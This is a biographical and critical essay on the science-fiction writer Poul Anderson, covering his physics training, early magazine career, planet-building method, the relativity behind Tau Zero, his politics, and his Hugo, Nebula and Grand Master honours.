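# Poul Anderson: His Career as a Science-Fiction Writer and His Late Novels on Machine Minds

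## How did a physics graduate come to write for a living?

Poul Anderson (25 November 1926 – 31 July 2001) was an American science fiction and fantasy writer who made his living by writing for half a century. He wrote about 85 novels and hundreds of stories, by the count in SF Encyclopedia's *Anderson, Poul*. He won the field's two main prizes, the Hugo and the Nebula, ten times in all. Readers know him best for novels such as *Brain Wave* (1954) and *Tau Zero* (1970), which work out the consequences of a single physical idea. In the 1990s he began writing about a future in which machine intelligences govern Earth and people can copy their minds into computers.

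### Childhood and university

Anderson was born in Bristol, Pennsylvania, to Danish parents. According to MN Writers Map's *Poul Anderson*, his father soon moved the family to Texas, where they spent ten years, and after his father died, his mother took the children to Denmark. They returned to the United States around the outbreak of the Second World War, living first in the Washington area and then on a small farm she bought in Minnesota.

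Anderson described what followed in "In Days of Old", a memoir he wrote for *A Poul Anderson Special*, the December 1998 tribute issue of the fan magazine *Lan's Lantern*. In Washington, when he was thirteen, a classmate named Neil Waldrop introduced him to science fiction magazines. After he moved to Minnesota, he fitted in badly at high school, and farm work and wartime fuel rationing cut him off from other company. He spent much of a tiny allowance on subscriptions, above all to *Astounding Science Fiction* (now *Analog*), and he and Waldrop posted each other stories and poems for comment. Neither planned to write for a living. Waldrop was going to be a doctor, and Anderson wanted to do nuclear research.

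The farm failed, and his mother took a library job at Carleton College, but she never touched the money she and her husband had saved for their sons' education. Anderson chose the University of Minnesota over Carleton. Minnesota's technical college taught almost no humanities, which appealed to him because high school English had put him off the whole subject. He learned history and literature later, mostly on his own.

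Anderson majored in physics, minored in chemistry and mathematics, and graduated with honours in 1948, according to Poole and Scott's *Freedom in the Future*, an interview with him that ran in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in the 1970s. The subject and year are not in doubt, but biographers disagree about which degree he took. The reference entry *Anderson, Poul 1926–2001* gives a BS, while other accounts give a BA. It was quite possibly a Bachelor of Physics instead. The programme for the University of Minnesota's *Cap and Gown Day Convocation* (1952) lists two of the university's own graduates, from 1944 and 1949, with "B. Physics" after their names. Anderson is not on the list, so the evidence is indirect, but that degree would explain why later writers translated it in two different ways.

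### The first stories

The atomic bombing of Japan prompted the story that started Anderson's career. Waldrop had also come to Minnesota, for its pre-medical course, and the two students discussed what the new weapons might lead to. One possibility was that radiation from a large enough nuclear war might cause mutations in the survivors' children. Anderson wrote this up as "Tomorrow's Children" on his mother's typewriter. He did all the writing, but Waldrop had developed so much of the idea that Anderson gave him a joint byline as F. N. Waldrop. Waldrop insisted on sending the story to *Astounding* rather than to a lesser magazine. Months later, after a summer job in the north woods, Anderson learned it had been accepted when his mother read him the letter over the telephone.

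*Astounding* printed "Tomorrow's Children" in March 1947. The story is set after a nuclear war whose widespread fallout has made mutation common. Anderson told Poole and Scott that it was "very pessimistic". They remembered it for its moral, that the people who still looked human had to learn to accept the others as individuals. Anderson agreed and said he had written sequels in which the standard human type was a minority. The first, "Logic", followed in July 1947. According to SF Encyclopedia, the two stories anticipated most of the concerns of 1950s science fiction about America after a third world war.

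Anderson's first printed piece probably dates from 1944 and the start of his career from 1947. Locus' *Poul Anderson* (1997), a profile in the field's trade magazine, dates his first story to 1947, when he was twenty. But SF Encyclopedia also lists "A Matter of Relativity" as his, a short-short published under the name P. Anderson in *Astounding* for September 1944, when he would have been seventeen and a subscriber. The memoir omits it and mentions only rejections from minor magazines in those years. In the *Reason* interview, however, he called the 1947 story his "first real publication", which allows for an earlier, minor one.

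"Tomorrow's Children" was an early piece of what readers now call hard science fiction. *Anderson, Poul 1926–2001* defines this as science fiction "with a scrupulously accurate scientific basis", which is a little too strict. In practice, the events of such a story should follow from known science plus a few stated assumptions, which may be large. Anderson doubted telepathy and did not believe in time travel, but he wrote about doubtful things anyway, on the principle that a writer assumes something and then explores the consequences. The science may also turn out to be wrong. Fifty years later, Anderson wrote that the mutation scenario in his first story had proved impossible, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1946. The story was still "hard" because two science students had reasoned it out from what people knew at the time.

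### John W. Campbell

The man who bought it was John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. Campbell handed out ideas as well as cheques. Anderson told Poole and Scott that probably more than half the classics in the field had begun as Campbell's suggestions to their authors, which is an admirer's guess with no count behind it, but it gives a fair idea of how the magazine's writers saw him. (The idea for "Tomorrow's Children" owed nothing to him. It reached his desk finished.)

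Anderson seems to have taken from Campbell, above all, a habit of argument. Campbell liked to attack whatever his readers took for granted, mainly to make them examine their premises rather than to convert them. Anderson gave an example from his own work, a story in which the winning characters believe that some version of feudalism is the best government for mankind. The interviewers assumed that he did not believe this himself. "Well, I don't know," he said, and added that it had seemed worth questioning one more thing that everybody accepts. His answer is a reason not to assume that he either shared or rejected his characters' opinions.

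Anderson and Campbell did not meet until 1951, when Anderson telephoned the office on his way home from Europe and Campbell talked with him for hours between tasks. Campbell sometimes caught his scientific mistakes. Anderson thought some of the editor's enthusiasms were eccentric, including psionics (supposed powers of the mind), but wrote in Lan's Lantern that Campbell never held the disagreement against him.

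### Leaving physics

By the time he graduated, Anderson had sold stories to the magazine he most admired, but his position was weaker than this suggests. Campbell had accepted the second story he sent, then rejected a whole series of them. No other editor wanted those either, which, Anderson said, "shows [Campbell] was right".

Anderson told Poole and Scott that he left physics because he realised around graduation that he might make a "second-rate scientist", which did not interest him much. He suspected that his chromosomes suited him better to writing. He also liked being his own boss, and called writing practically the last free enterprise. He did not claim it was a sacred calling, and said that if he inherited a million dollars tax-free, he would probably still write occasionally, but less.

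Chance plays a larger part in the 1998 memoir. During his last year at university Anderson looked for a job, but there was a recession and, by his own account, his heart was not in the search. He resumed it in the autumn of 1948 and gradually gave it up. Meanwhile Campbell had begun buying again. Anderson's third sale got the cover of the December 1948 issue, and a string of others followed. Elsewhere in the memoir he says he "sort of drifted" into the profession. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if he judged his talent for physics early but became confident about writing only as his stories sold. At graduation he had little evidence that he could make a living from fiction, and he seems to have found out by trying.

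Anderson could afford to try writing for a living because he was twenty-one and single, and his light housekeeping room in Minneapolis cost him little. Older writers with more to lose were making the opposite choice. Isaac Asimov, who had a doctorate in biochemistry and was already an established name in *Astounding*, took a full-time teaching post at Boston University in 1949 because, according to a history of the period on the publisher Baen's website, he had never made a living from science fiction and had no reason to think he ever could.

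Anderson worked as a freelance writer from 1948 "except for occasional temporary jobs", according to the entry *Anderson, Poul 1926–2001*, and his memoir supports this. He was financially on his own from that autumn, and the only later job he mentions is one in Colorado in the summer of 1949. He took it mainly for a change of scene and quit early to hitchhike to a science fiction convention in Cincinnati. The early 1950s are a better date for when writing began to pay comfortably. By 1951 his income from it could pay for several months of cycling and staying in youth hostels overseas.

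Anderson never regretted the degree. He told Poole and Scott that he thought he would choose physics again, because it is the core science and almost nobody can get a good grounding in it alone, whereas people have at least some hope of teaching themselves many other subjects. He had learned physics at university and taught himself the history that fills so much of his fiction.

### Minneapolis and the magazine market

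Anderson met his colleagues after the magazine *Thrilling Wonder Stories* printed his letter to the editor with his address. A local fan named Redd Boggs saw it and invited him to the next meeting of the Minneapolis Fantasy Society, a club of science fiction readers, most of them young men just back from the war. Clifford Simak, an established writer, was there on the first night. Some of the members talked in a bar until it closed and then in a coffee shop until dawn.

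Apart from Anderson and Simak, three members had serious ambitions to write. One published a single mystery novel and went into technical writing. Theodore Cogswell, who taught English at the university, sold some vivid stories over a few years and then stopped. The third, Gordon R. Dickson, once had the room next to Anderson's in a student rooming house, and his writing career lasted as long as Anderson's. He and Anderson read each other's manuscripts, traded ideas and sometimes wrote together, most happily in the comic "Hoka" stories. In old age, Anderson wondered whether people would remember the two of them for those stories.

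For a beginner, the market was almost entirely magazines. Anderson wrote his first novel, the Norse fantasy *The Broken Sword*, in the summer after he graduated, but it wasn't published until 1954. Short fiction sold, and at the end of the 1940s he could usually place stories that Campbell refused elsewhere, though for less money. He sent some stories straight to *Planet Stories*, a pulp (a cheap fiction magazine) that specialised in space opera, or adventure among the planets. He sold it only about a dozen stories, but by his account they gave him a blood-and-thunder reputation that he never lost with some readers.

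Two newer magazines gave Anderson more places to sell his stories. *Galaxy* began brilliantly, but its editor, Horace Gold, rewrote stories without asking their authors, and after one such experience Anderson stopped writing with *Galaxy* in mind. *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* suited him much better. Its editor, Anthony Boucher, wanted style and originality, accepted anything from slapstick to theology, and suggested changes instead of making them himself. When a character in one story mixed martinis in a shaker, Boucher wrote to say that they should be stirred in a pitcher.

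In *Classic Poul Anderson Interview* (Truesdale and McGuire, 1975), Anderson said that more markets give writers more money and more chance to experiment, and that he regretted the shrinking of the short story market for both reasons. He had also learned "the hard way" that there was no point in writing books he did not want to write. They sold, but he could make as much or more from work he enjoyed.

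His writing career grew quickly. According to SF Encyclopedia, he published seven stories in 1950 and nineteen in 1953. Magazines also ran versions of three novels in 1953: the fantasy *Three Hearts and Three Lions*, in Boucher's magazine; the space opera *War of Two Worlds*, as "Silent Victory"; and the first part of *Brain Wave*.

Between those two years he published his first book, *Vault of the Ages*, a novel for young readers about a boy who defies his tribe's taboo on science in a ruined future. It came out in 1952. The bibliography in *Anderson, Poul 1926–2001* lists the Winston edition under that year, and Robert Sabella's timeline in Lan's Lantern gives the same date. SF Encyclopedia gives both 1950 and 1952 in the same sentence.

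In the autumn of 1953 Anderson left Minnesota for the San Francisco Bay area, where Boucher lived. Karen Kruse, whom he had met at the previous year's world convention in Chicago, had already moved there. They married that December. She became his first reader and contributed so much to some stories that he shared the byline with her.

Anderson and his wife, Karen, came home from their honeymoon to a stack of telegrams from his agent. *Space Science Fiction*, the obscure magazine that had started serialising *Brain Wave*, had folded after one instalment, but Ballantine Books had seen the manuscript. Ballantine had just begun publishing science fiction of some quality and paid correspondingly good advances. It wanted the novel if Anderson would make certain changes, and offered to fly him to New York to discuss them. He took Karen along on the overnight flight. He did not entirely agree with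 the editor about what needed fixing, but he made the changes.

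## What did he write, and how did he use his physics?

Anderson used his physics most directly to invent planets. He told Poole and Scott that too many science fiction stories were set on worlds exactly like Earth except for the map and the history, with people exactly like us except for some customs out of an anthropology book. He took a better approach from Hal Clement, whom he called the real master of imaginary worlds. Clement's planets were extreme, but Anderson wanted milder ones where people might be able to live, though still not near copies of Earth. He would make a few assumptions about a world and then work out the rest using astrophysics and orbital mechanics. He called this "disciplined imagination" and said it wasn't very difficult once you got the hang of it.

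He worked in a fixed order. Mitch Wagner, in Reactor's *Air war in the stone age* (2010), describes a foreword in which Anderson starts with a star, works out what planets it might have, then the ecology of those planets, and only then the species that might come to dominate one. Early choices limit later ones. A very large star, for instance, dies young and destroys any habitable planet near it, so a writer who picks one has probably ruled out intelligent natives. Creative Computing (1983) built that rule into a world-building program for home computers, which it based partly on a guide by Anderson called *How to Build a Planet*. (A booklet with the same title, by Anderson and the science writer Stephen Gillett, followed in 1991, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Gillett, Stephen L*.)

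*Unusual Heavenly Bodies* (2012), a fan's catalogue from Poul Anderson's Cosmic Environments, lists some of the results. The planet Woden has two and a half times Earth's gravity, but its sun is so energetic that animals there can grow massive anyway. Jupiter has solid land in some of the stories because that was a reasonable assumption when Anderson wrote them.

### The Man Who Counts

In his introduction to Anderson's longest series in Baen's *Planets and Profits*, Hank Davis calls *The Man Who Counts* a prime example of the method. *Astounding* serialised the novel in early 1958. Ace Books then published it as *War of the Wing-Men*, a title Anderson hated.

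The story takes place on Diomedes, a planet with twice Earth's diameter and no heavy metals. Surface gravity is proportional to a planet's density times its radius, so a world twice as wide as Earth and half as dense has about the same gravity. Such a world also has four times Earth's mass, and gas needs a speed about 40 per cent higher to escape from it, so it can hold a deeper and thicker atmosphere. Thicker air gives wings more lift, which allows an intelligent animal the size of a human, too heavy to fly on Earth, to fly on Diomedes.

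The lack of metal also keeps the natives in the Stone Age. Anderson also made the large assumption that the planet's axis tilts by nearly 90 degrees. Over much of Diomedes the sun therefore never rises in winter and never sets in summer, and most of the natives have to migrate with the seasons. As a result, most Diomedeans mate once a year, after the migration, and bring up the children communally, but one people has come to breed all year round and to marry. Each side finds the other disgusting, which is one reason they are at war.

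The merchant Nicholas van Rijn, his employee Eric Wace, and Sandra Tamarin, heir to the throne of another planet, land in the middle of this when someone sabotages their aircraft. Diomedean proteins are poisonous to humans, so the plot's deadline is when their own food runs out, in a few months. They can reach the nearest trading post only by having the natives carry a message there. Van Rijn picks the losing side, reorganises its army, and wins the war to get the message sent.

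The physical reasoning holds up better than some of the plotting. The reader's review *"War of the Wing Men" aka "The Man Who Counts"* (2022) praises the world-building and the solution to the sexual mystery, but complains that van Rijn's schemes depend on remarkable luck about half the time. The reviewer also didn't believe that winged aliens would rally to a speech from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. That seems fair, since Anderson could use a planet's density to work out what kind of animal could fly there, but had no comparable laws for what would move that animal to fight.

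### Tau Zero

In *Tau Zero* (1970), which he expanded from a 1967 magazine serial, Anderson built a whole novel on one equation. Tau is a quantity in special relativity. For a ship moving at speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light,

τ = √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The time that passes on the ship is the time that passes on Earth multiplied by tau. When the ship is at rest, tau is 1 and the two times are equal. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, tau is 0.8, so the crew age eight years while their friends at home age ten. As the ship approaches the speed of light, tau approaches zero, and in principle the crew could watch the universe evolve in a brief period of their lives. Skulls in the Stars' *Tau Zero, by Poul Anderson* (2025) calls this the central conceit of the book.

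A ship gets to very low values of tau surprisingly soon if it just keeps accelerating at one gravity, which the crew would feel as their normal weight. Gibbs (1996), in an explanation of relativistic rockets, gives the formula. If *T* is the time aboard and *t* the time on Earth, then

*t* = (*c*/*g*) sinh(*gT*/*c*)

Here *c*/*g* is about 0.97 years, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially once its argument is above about 2. After the first couple of years, each year aboard multiplies the time that has passed on Earth by about 2.8.

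| Years aboard | Years on Earth | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 14,700 | 0.00007 |

By the fifth year the ship is travelling at 99.993 per cent of the speed of light and can hardly go faster, but tau can keep falling for as long as the engine runs.

Fuel is the obvious difficulty. Gibbs calculates that even a perfectly efficient rocket would need 886 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of payload to fly to the star Vega, 27 light years away, and stop there. Anderson's ship, the *Leonora Christine*, avoids this problem by using a design that the physicist Robert Bussard published in 1960. A Bussard ramjet collects its fuel on the way, using magnetic fields to scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars, which it then fuses. Many writers of the period borrowed the ramjet as a convenient prop, but *When Ramjets Ruled Science Fiction* (2018) observes that it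 is one of the centrepieces of *Tau Zero*.

The ship carries fifty people towards a star about 33 light years away. It is meant to speed up for the first half of the trip and slow down for the second. According to Black Gate's *The Beating Heart of Science Fiction*, the crew expect to spend five years aboard while more than thirty pass on Earth. (At a steady one gravity, Gibbs's formula gives nearly seven years aboard, so the ship would have to accelerate or brake harder than that for at least part of the way.) Then the ship hits a small nebula, which wrecks the system for slowing down.

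The crew can't go outside and mend it without switching off the engine's fields, which also shield them from the gas ahead. At their speed, that gas would kill them. They need to find somewhere much emptier, out between the galaxies, and they can only get there within their lifetimes by accelerating harder and driving tau down further. By then, everyone they knew on Earth is long dead. Eventually they outlast the universe, which collapses and explodes again in a new Big Bang, and they look for a planet in the new universe.

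The time dilation is sound physics, but the ship's design probably wouldn't work. Jackson (2016), in *John Ford Fishback and the Leonora Christine*, explains the main objection, which Fishback worked out as an MIT undergraduate for his bachelor's thesis. The incoming gas pushes on the magnetic scoop, and the coils that generate the field have to bear the load. At a constant acceleration of one gravity, coils with the strength of diamond would fail when tau reached about 1/2,000, and graphene would last until about 1/6,000. By Gibbs's formula, the ship would reach those limits after roughly eight and nine years aboard. Jackson estimates that the voyage in the novel would take about fifty. Anderson could hardly have known this when he wrote the serial, since Fishback's paper came out in 1969.

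Other objections are more basic. Ordinary hydrogen is extremely hard to fuse in a reactor. Engineers who commented on Jackson's article added that, by later calculations, a magnetic scoop produces more drag than the fusion can overcome, so a Bussard ramjet would work best as a brake, which the *Leonora Christine* lacks. The ending is also dated. Anderson assumed that the universe would eventually collapse, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. Even if it did collapse, no known physics would let a ship survive the next Big Bang. The novel still counts as hard science fiction, as "Tomorrow's Children" does despite its impossible mutations.

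When Locus asked him in 1997 which five books he would want people to remember, Anderson named *Tau Zero* first and called it "somewhat of a tour de force". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who lived nearby, recalled in a note to Jackson's article that Anderson wrote it in a few months because he needed the money. By Benford's account, the hardcover also had a word limit, and Anderson wished he had taken longer to polish and expand the book. *Remembering Tau Zero* (2004), on Centauri Dreams, reports that several scientists said the novel got them into physics or engineering. Few people praise the characters. SF Encyclopedia calls them soap-operatic, and in *'Tau Zero' by Poul Anderson* (2025), a reader likes the premise but calls the writing stilted and the people two-dimensional.

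### Brain Wave

*Brain Wave* (1954) also starts from a single assumption, though a much more arbitrary one. For millions of years the solar system has been drifting through a field that slows certain electrical and chemical processes, including those in nerve cells. When Earth moves out of the field, every brain on the planet starts working faster, and both people and animals become more intelligent.

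No known physics suggests that such a field exists, but Anderson only needed a cause that would act on everybody at once, so that he could follow the consequences. By the end, most of humanity has outgrown Earth and leaves for the stars. The people who used to be mentally disabled, now bright enough to manage for themselves, inherit the planet along with the cleverer animals. SF Encyclopedia ranks the book as very nearly his finest, and notes that Vernor Vinge later expanded the idea in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Anderson told Locus that he wished he got really good single ideas more often, the kind "you can run all over the field with". He was talking about *The Enemy Stars*, another early novel, but added that *Brain Wave* could be on his list as well.

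### The Technic History

Much of Anderson's other science fiction belongs to future histories, invented chronologies that each contain many separate stories. The largest is the Technic History, which by Baen's account begins in the twenty-second century and covers more than five thousand years. He published it between 1951 and 1985, well out of chronological order. He had not planned it. He would write a story, think of a sequel, and then realise that a third story he had thought separate tied in with the other two. By the mid-1970s he needed practically a concordance to avoid contradicting himself.

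The early part centers on van Rijn, who first appeared in 1956. He is fat, vulgar and cunning, mangles English, and would rather sell things to his enemies than fight them. He is a leading member of the Polesotechnic League, an association of interstellar traders whose name Karen Anderson coined from the Greek for "selling skills". Poul Anderson wrote that some readers couldn't stand van Rijn, but that he was "probably the most popular character I ever hit upon". The later part, set several centuries afterwards, centers on Dominic Flandry, an intelligence agent of the Terran Empire who knows that the empire is going to fall.

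Anderson explained to Poole and Scott how the one period leads to the other. The cycle starts with two inventions, a cheap, simple source of nuclear energy and a faster-than-light drive. He admitted that almost any physicist would call faster-than-light travel impossible, but he assumed that we don't yet know all the laws of nature. People spread among the stars. Automation lets one person run an operation that would once have taken a huge corporate bureaucracy, so individual enterprise revives on this frontier and merchant princes grow rich.

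These merchants then find it in their interest to stifle further free enterprise. Their League, which Anderson modelled on the medieval Hanseatic League, becomes a loose cartel with its own currency and combat forces. Governments can act only within their own territory, but the companies can act anywhere, so the companies increasingly control the governments. But the League is too rich and proud, and too quick to use bribery or violence. It collapses, and about a century of chaos follows.

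Someone ends the chaos by founding an empire, as humans usually do. Anderson based the Terran Empire mainly on Rome. It expands, stops expanding and becomes corrupt, and its people lose heart. He said that what mattered in Rome's fall was that the Romans "stopped living for Rome", and he dismissed the idea that debauchery caused it. A younger, aggressive species called the Merseians presses on the frontier, and the two empires wear each other out as the Byzantines and Persians once did. Flandry hopes only to keep the Empire going for his own lifetime. After the dark age that follows, a distant human colony develops the Commonalty, an organisation that sells many of the services a government would provide. Anderson got that idea from a private Scandinavian company that offered ambulances and fire protection by subscription.

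He was careful about scale even here. He set most of this history within a few hundred light years of Earth, because a sphere of that size already contains several million stars, and he thought few people, even in science fiction, realised how big the universe is.

### The other series and the fantasies

He had begun an earlier future history around 1950, deliberately imitating Robert Heinlein, who had originated the form. This was evidently the Psychotechnic League series, in which humanity spreads into the solar system and then the galaxy, while characters argue about automation and how to keep a growing society free. He gave it up because the real world kept catching up with it; "World War III did not come off on schedule," he told Poole and Scott.

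The Time Patrol stories, first collected as *Guardians of Time* (1960), follow agents who protect history from people who would change it. A smaller series follows colonists who settle the planet Rustum on laissez-faire principles. The Hokas, in his stories with Dickson, are teddy-bear-like aliens who take every story literally and act it out. In the 1990s he began another series with *Harvest of Stars*.

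SF Encyclopedia suggests that Anderson may be the only leading American science fiction writer of his generation who also wrote a large body of important fantasy. *The Broken Sword* is the bleakest of these books. Its hero, a human stolen and raised by elves, carries a cursed sword that must kill whenever he draws it. In an essay reprinted in Lan's Lantern, Sandra Miesel traces the sword to one Norse saga and its breaking and reforging to another. She also shows how Anderson adapted the metre of Icelandic verse for his own poems. In the lighter *Three Hearts and Three Lions*, a man from the Second World War is sent into a world of faerie, where he fights for order against chaos.

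### His politics

Anderson described his outlook to Locus as "a libertarian predilection, a prejudice in favor of individual freedom". He said it was partly emotional and partly an intellectual "distrust of large, encompassing systems", which he based on the historical record and on theory, including chaos theory.

Anderson could sound very radical, but he thought of a wholly free society as a direction to move in, and did not believe that anyone yet knew how to reach it or what it would look like. In *Science Fiction and Freedom*, a speech to a convention in Phoenix, he listed things he would like to get rid of, including tariffs, the Federal Reserve, conscription, income tax, Social Security and public schools (Anderson, 1978). He added that nobody could do all this overnight, that "maybe some of it should not be done at all", and that experiment would show which parts should.

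He was just as cautious with Poole and Scott. He told them he had started out with fairly standard twentieth-century opinions, and that a couple of friends who were dedicated nineteenth-century liberals had gradually argued him out of them. But he thought complete laissez-faire had not worked very well in practice, "any more than my imaginary" League did. He preferred the eighteenth-century liberalism of the American founders, which he thought had never had a fair trial. He also thought landowners had no right to ruin land for future generations, and he compared environmental rules to quarantine.

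Anderson concluded from the history of medieval Iceland that anarchism is "a nice idea as long as only nice people are involved". The Icelanders had assemblies that made law and judged disputes, but no executive. If you won your case, you had to collect the damages yourself, and if the other man was stronger, you might get nothing. Over the centuries, weaker people put themselves under the protection of powerful families. The families' feuds grew worse until, in the thirteenth century, one faction sought help from the King of Norway, and Iceland lost its independence.

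Critics have often attacked the van Rijn stories as conservative. According to SF Encyclopedia, reading them that way takes some effort, and Anderson does not follow through on the recipe for corporate rule that they seem to offer. Wagner objects that Anderson is far too confident in *The Man Who Counts* that old enemies will make peace once peace is profitable. That is a reasonable complaint about the book, which Anderson himself called probably his most explicitly pro-capitalist novel. It is much less convincing as a complaint about the series, because he went on to have the merchants ruin their own civilisation.

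He made that remark in a letter to a libertarian society (Anderson, 1983, in *Thoughts On the Awards*), where he also said that he almost never had a message: "I'm a storyteller, not a preacher." He was puzzled that people so often called his story "No Truce with Kings" a libertarian tract. Its characters do speak out against planned societies, but the society they defend is feudal. Some libertarians objected to his novel *The Winter of the World*, which suggests that human beings may be by nature unable to keep free institutions for long. I am somewhat skeptical of his disclaimer about messages, since he clearly returned to the same questions on purpose, but his stories do give different answers to them.

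### His characters, and the women in particular

Poole and Scott asked whether Anderson wrote about "the men who count", a phrase from an earlier article in their magazine. "I suppose so, mostly," he said, because such people tend to have the most interesting lives. They also detected some elitism. He replied that talent is unevenly spread, so a minority will always do the great work in any field. He said a wise society would let anyone with the ability join that minority and would not exalt one kind of talent over another.

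The criticism of his female characters is harder to answer. SF Encyclopedia singles out *After Doomsday* (1962), which has a spaceship crewed by hysterical women, as later coming to seem laughably anti-feminist. Poole and Scott told Anderson that the women in *Satan's World* all seemed either weak and clinging or coldly efficient. He said other people had made the same criticism, and that this was just "the way that particular story went". He offered *The Dancer from Atlantis* as a counterexample, since the whole book was a portrait of an indomitable woman.

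Anderson wrote other strong heroines, which matters because one alone would do little to rebut a complaint about a pattern. Wagner finds Sandra Tamarin as tough, brave and hard-working as anyone else in *The Man Who Counts*, and sees none of the sexism he expected from a 1958 novel. The 2022 review of the same book describes her more dryly, as inevitably tall and busty.

Anderson's own opinions about the sexes were traditional, though he held them tentatively. In the same interview he said that individual women had shown high ability in every field, and that nobody really knew how far the average differences between the sexes were innate, though he suspected some were. He saw no reason why women shouldn't be doctors, but the idea of women as combat soldiers or coal miners "just doesn't sit well", and he thought men should do the hard and dangerous work because they were more expendable.

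## What did his awards and offices recognise?

Anderson won seven Hugos and three Nebulas, which are chosen by different groups of voters. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) vote for the Hugo, and anyone can buy a membership, so it is mainly a readers' prize. The Nebula is voted on by members of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA), who are professionals judging each other. Anderson told Truesdale and McGuire that he liked having two awards with different voters because they spread the recognition around, and he thought it meant more when both went to the same work.

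Both awards now sort fiction by length. A short story has fewer than 7,500 words, a novelette fewer than 17,500 and a novella fewer than 40,000, and anything longer is a novel. When Anderson won his first Hugos, in 1961 and 1964, a single prize covered everything shorter than a novel, so "No Truce with Kings", a novella, won what SF Encyclopedia lists as Best Short Story.

The table follows the Science Fiction Awards Database, which Locus publishes, and gives the year of each ceremony.

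| Year | Story | Hugo category | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | "The Longest Voyage" | Short fiction | – |
| 1964 | "No Truce with Kings" | Short fiction | – |
| 1969 | "The Sharing of Flesh" | Novelette | – |
| 1972 | "The Queen of Air and Darkness" | Novella | Won, as novelette |
| 1973 | "Goat Song" | Novelette | Won, as novelette |
| 1979 | "Hunter's Moon" | Novelette | – |
| 1982 | "The Saturn Game" | Novella | Won, as novella |

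SFWA presented the first Nebulas in 1966, so the first two stories could not have won one. Three of the other five won both the Hugo and the Nebula. "The Queen of Air and Darkness" appears under two categories because the Hugos had no novelette prize in 1972.

### Two of the winning stories

"The Queen of Air and Darkness" takes place on Roland, a thinly settled colony planet where people in the far north believe in elf-like beings who steal children. When Barbro Cullen's small son disappears, she hires a private detective, Eric Sherrinford, to find him. Sherrinford works out that the elves are the planet's natives, who can read human minds and use illusions taken from human legends to hold back the colonists. He sees through the illusions and gets the boy back.

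The detective owes a good deal to Sherlock Holmes, and Anderson was a serious Holmes hobbyist. According to *Anderson, Poul 1926–2001*, he belonged to the Baker Street Irregulars and was secretary of the Scowrers, another Holmes society, from 1957 to 1962. In a retrospective on SFWA's website, the novelist Judith Tarr cites the story as an example of how he brought scientific rigour into the world of Faerie.

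In "The Saturn Game", the crew of a ship on a years-long voyage to Saturn pass the time with an improvised fantasy game, each playing a character in an invented kingdom. Some of them land on the icy moon Iapetus. The landscape looks so much like their kingdom that they slip back into the game, take a risk they should have refused, and have an accident. To survive, they have to concentrate on the real moon instead of the fantasy.

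Both stories are science fiction about people so attracted to a fantasy that it puts them in danger. Anderson was unusually well placed to write them because he could work out the conditions on a moon of Saturn and knew from writing fantasy novels what made an elf queen appealing.

### Why did the novels lose?

All ten of Anderson's Hugo and Nebula awards went to shorter fiction, though his novels were also nominated. According to the Locus database, eight of his shorter works reached the Hugo ballot and seven won, while none of his seven nominated novels did. These counts exclude the Retro Hugos that recent conventions have given for the distant past. On the Nebula ballot, three of his seven shorter works won and none of his five novels did.

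The novels had strong rivals for the Hugo. *The High Crusade* lost to Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, *Tau Zero* to Larry Niven's *Ringworld*, *The People of the Wind* to Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, and *Fire Time* to Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*. But the stories had rivals too, so bad luck can hardly explain the whole difference in results.

Anderson was probably better at shorter lengths. SF Encyclopedia suggests that his short stories and novelettes may be his finest work, and singles out "Kyrie" (1968), which fits a convent on the Moon, telepathy, a black hole and an alien made of energy into a few pages. "Kyrie" was nominated for a Nebula but didn't win, so this judgement isn't based simply on prizes. SF Encyclopedia also finds a certain sameness in his characters, which is easier to forgive in a forty-page story than in a novel, where the reader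 spends much longer with them.

SF Encyclopedia calls it remarkable that none of Anderson's novels won "any sf award of any stature" before *Genesis* (2000), which is set in a far future where machine intelligences have replaced humanity. In 2001, the year he died, *Genesis* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, named after the editor who bought his first stories.

The Locus database lists five earlier prizes for novels. Two are fantasy awards, so they don't contradict a claim about science fiction. *Hrolf Kraki's Saga*, his retelling of a Norse legend, won a British Fantasy Award in 1974, and *A Midsummer Tempest*, set in a world where Shakespeare's plays are history, won a Mythopoeic Award in 1975. The other three went to science fiction novels and are harder to dismiss. *Tau Zero* won Japan's Seiun Award for best foreign novel in 1993. In 1995 *The Stars Are Also Fire*, from his late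 series about machine rule and copied minds, won the Prometheus Award for best novel, and the much older *The Star Fox* entered the Prometheus Hall of Fame.

The Prometheus comes from a small society that applies a political test, so its stature is debatable. The Seiun is Japan's best-known science fiction award, and SF Encyclopedia itself lists it among Anderson's honours at the end of his entry. The claim is true of the main American and British science fiction awards, but it is too strong as stated.

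### President of SFWA

Anderson was president of SFWA in 1972–73. Two years later, when Truesdale and McGuire asked how many people voted for the Nebulas, he said that as president he had become very conscious that too few members did, and that the voters were not a statistically significant percentage of the membership. He thought later efforts to raise the number had had some success. He also defended members who did not vote, because in his experience those who had not read enough in a category tended to leave it blank.

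His remark affects how much his own Nebulas should count, particularly the one he won for "Goat Song" in 1973, probably while he was still president. In a small electorate, a few friends could swing the result. However, the separate and much larger Hugo electorate also chose "Goat Song" that year, and it gave Hugos to his other two Nebula-winning stories as well. There is no good reason to think that his office helped him.

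He was also a regional vice chair of the Mystery Writers of America in 1959, and Tarr credits him with helping to found the Society for Creative Anachronism, a medieval re-enactment group. She argues that he deserved the title of Grand Master for this kind of service as well as for his books.

### When did he become a Grand Master?

Sources variously date Anderson's Grand Master award to 1978, 1997 and 1998. The award honours a living writer for a lifetime's work, and SFWA's officers choose the winner without a general vote, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *SFWA Grand Master Award*.

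The two later dates are both right. SFWA states that it named him its sixteenth Grand Master in 1997 and held the ceremony in 1998. The association names its awards after the year they cover and presents them the following spring. SFWA's *1997 Nebula Awards* lists that year's presentation in Santa Fe on 2 May 1998. The same pattern holds for the next Grand Master, Hal Clement, from whom Anderson had learned to design fictional planets. Locus Online (1999) reported that Clement would become the 1998 Grand Master at a banquet in May 1999.

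This confirmation is useful because SFWA's own list contains at least one error. It dates L. Sprague de Camp's title to 2015, although he died in 2000.

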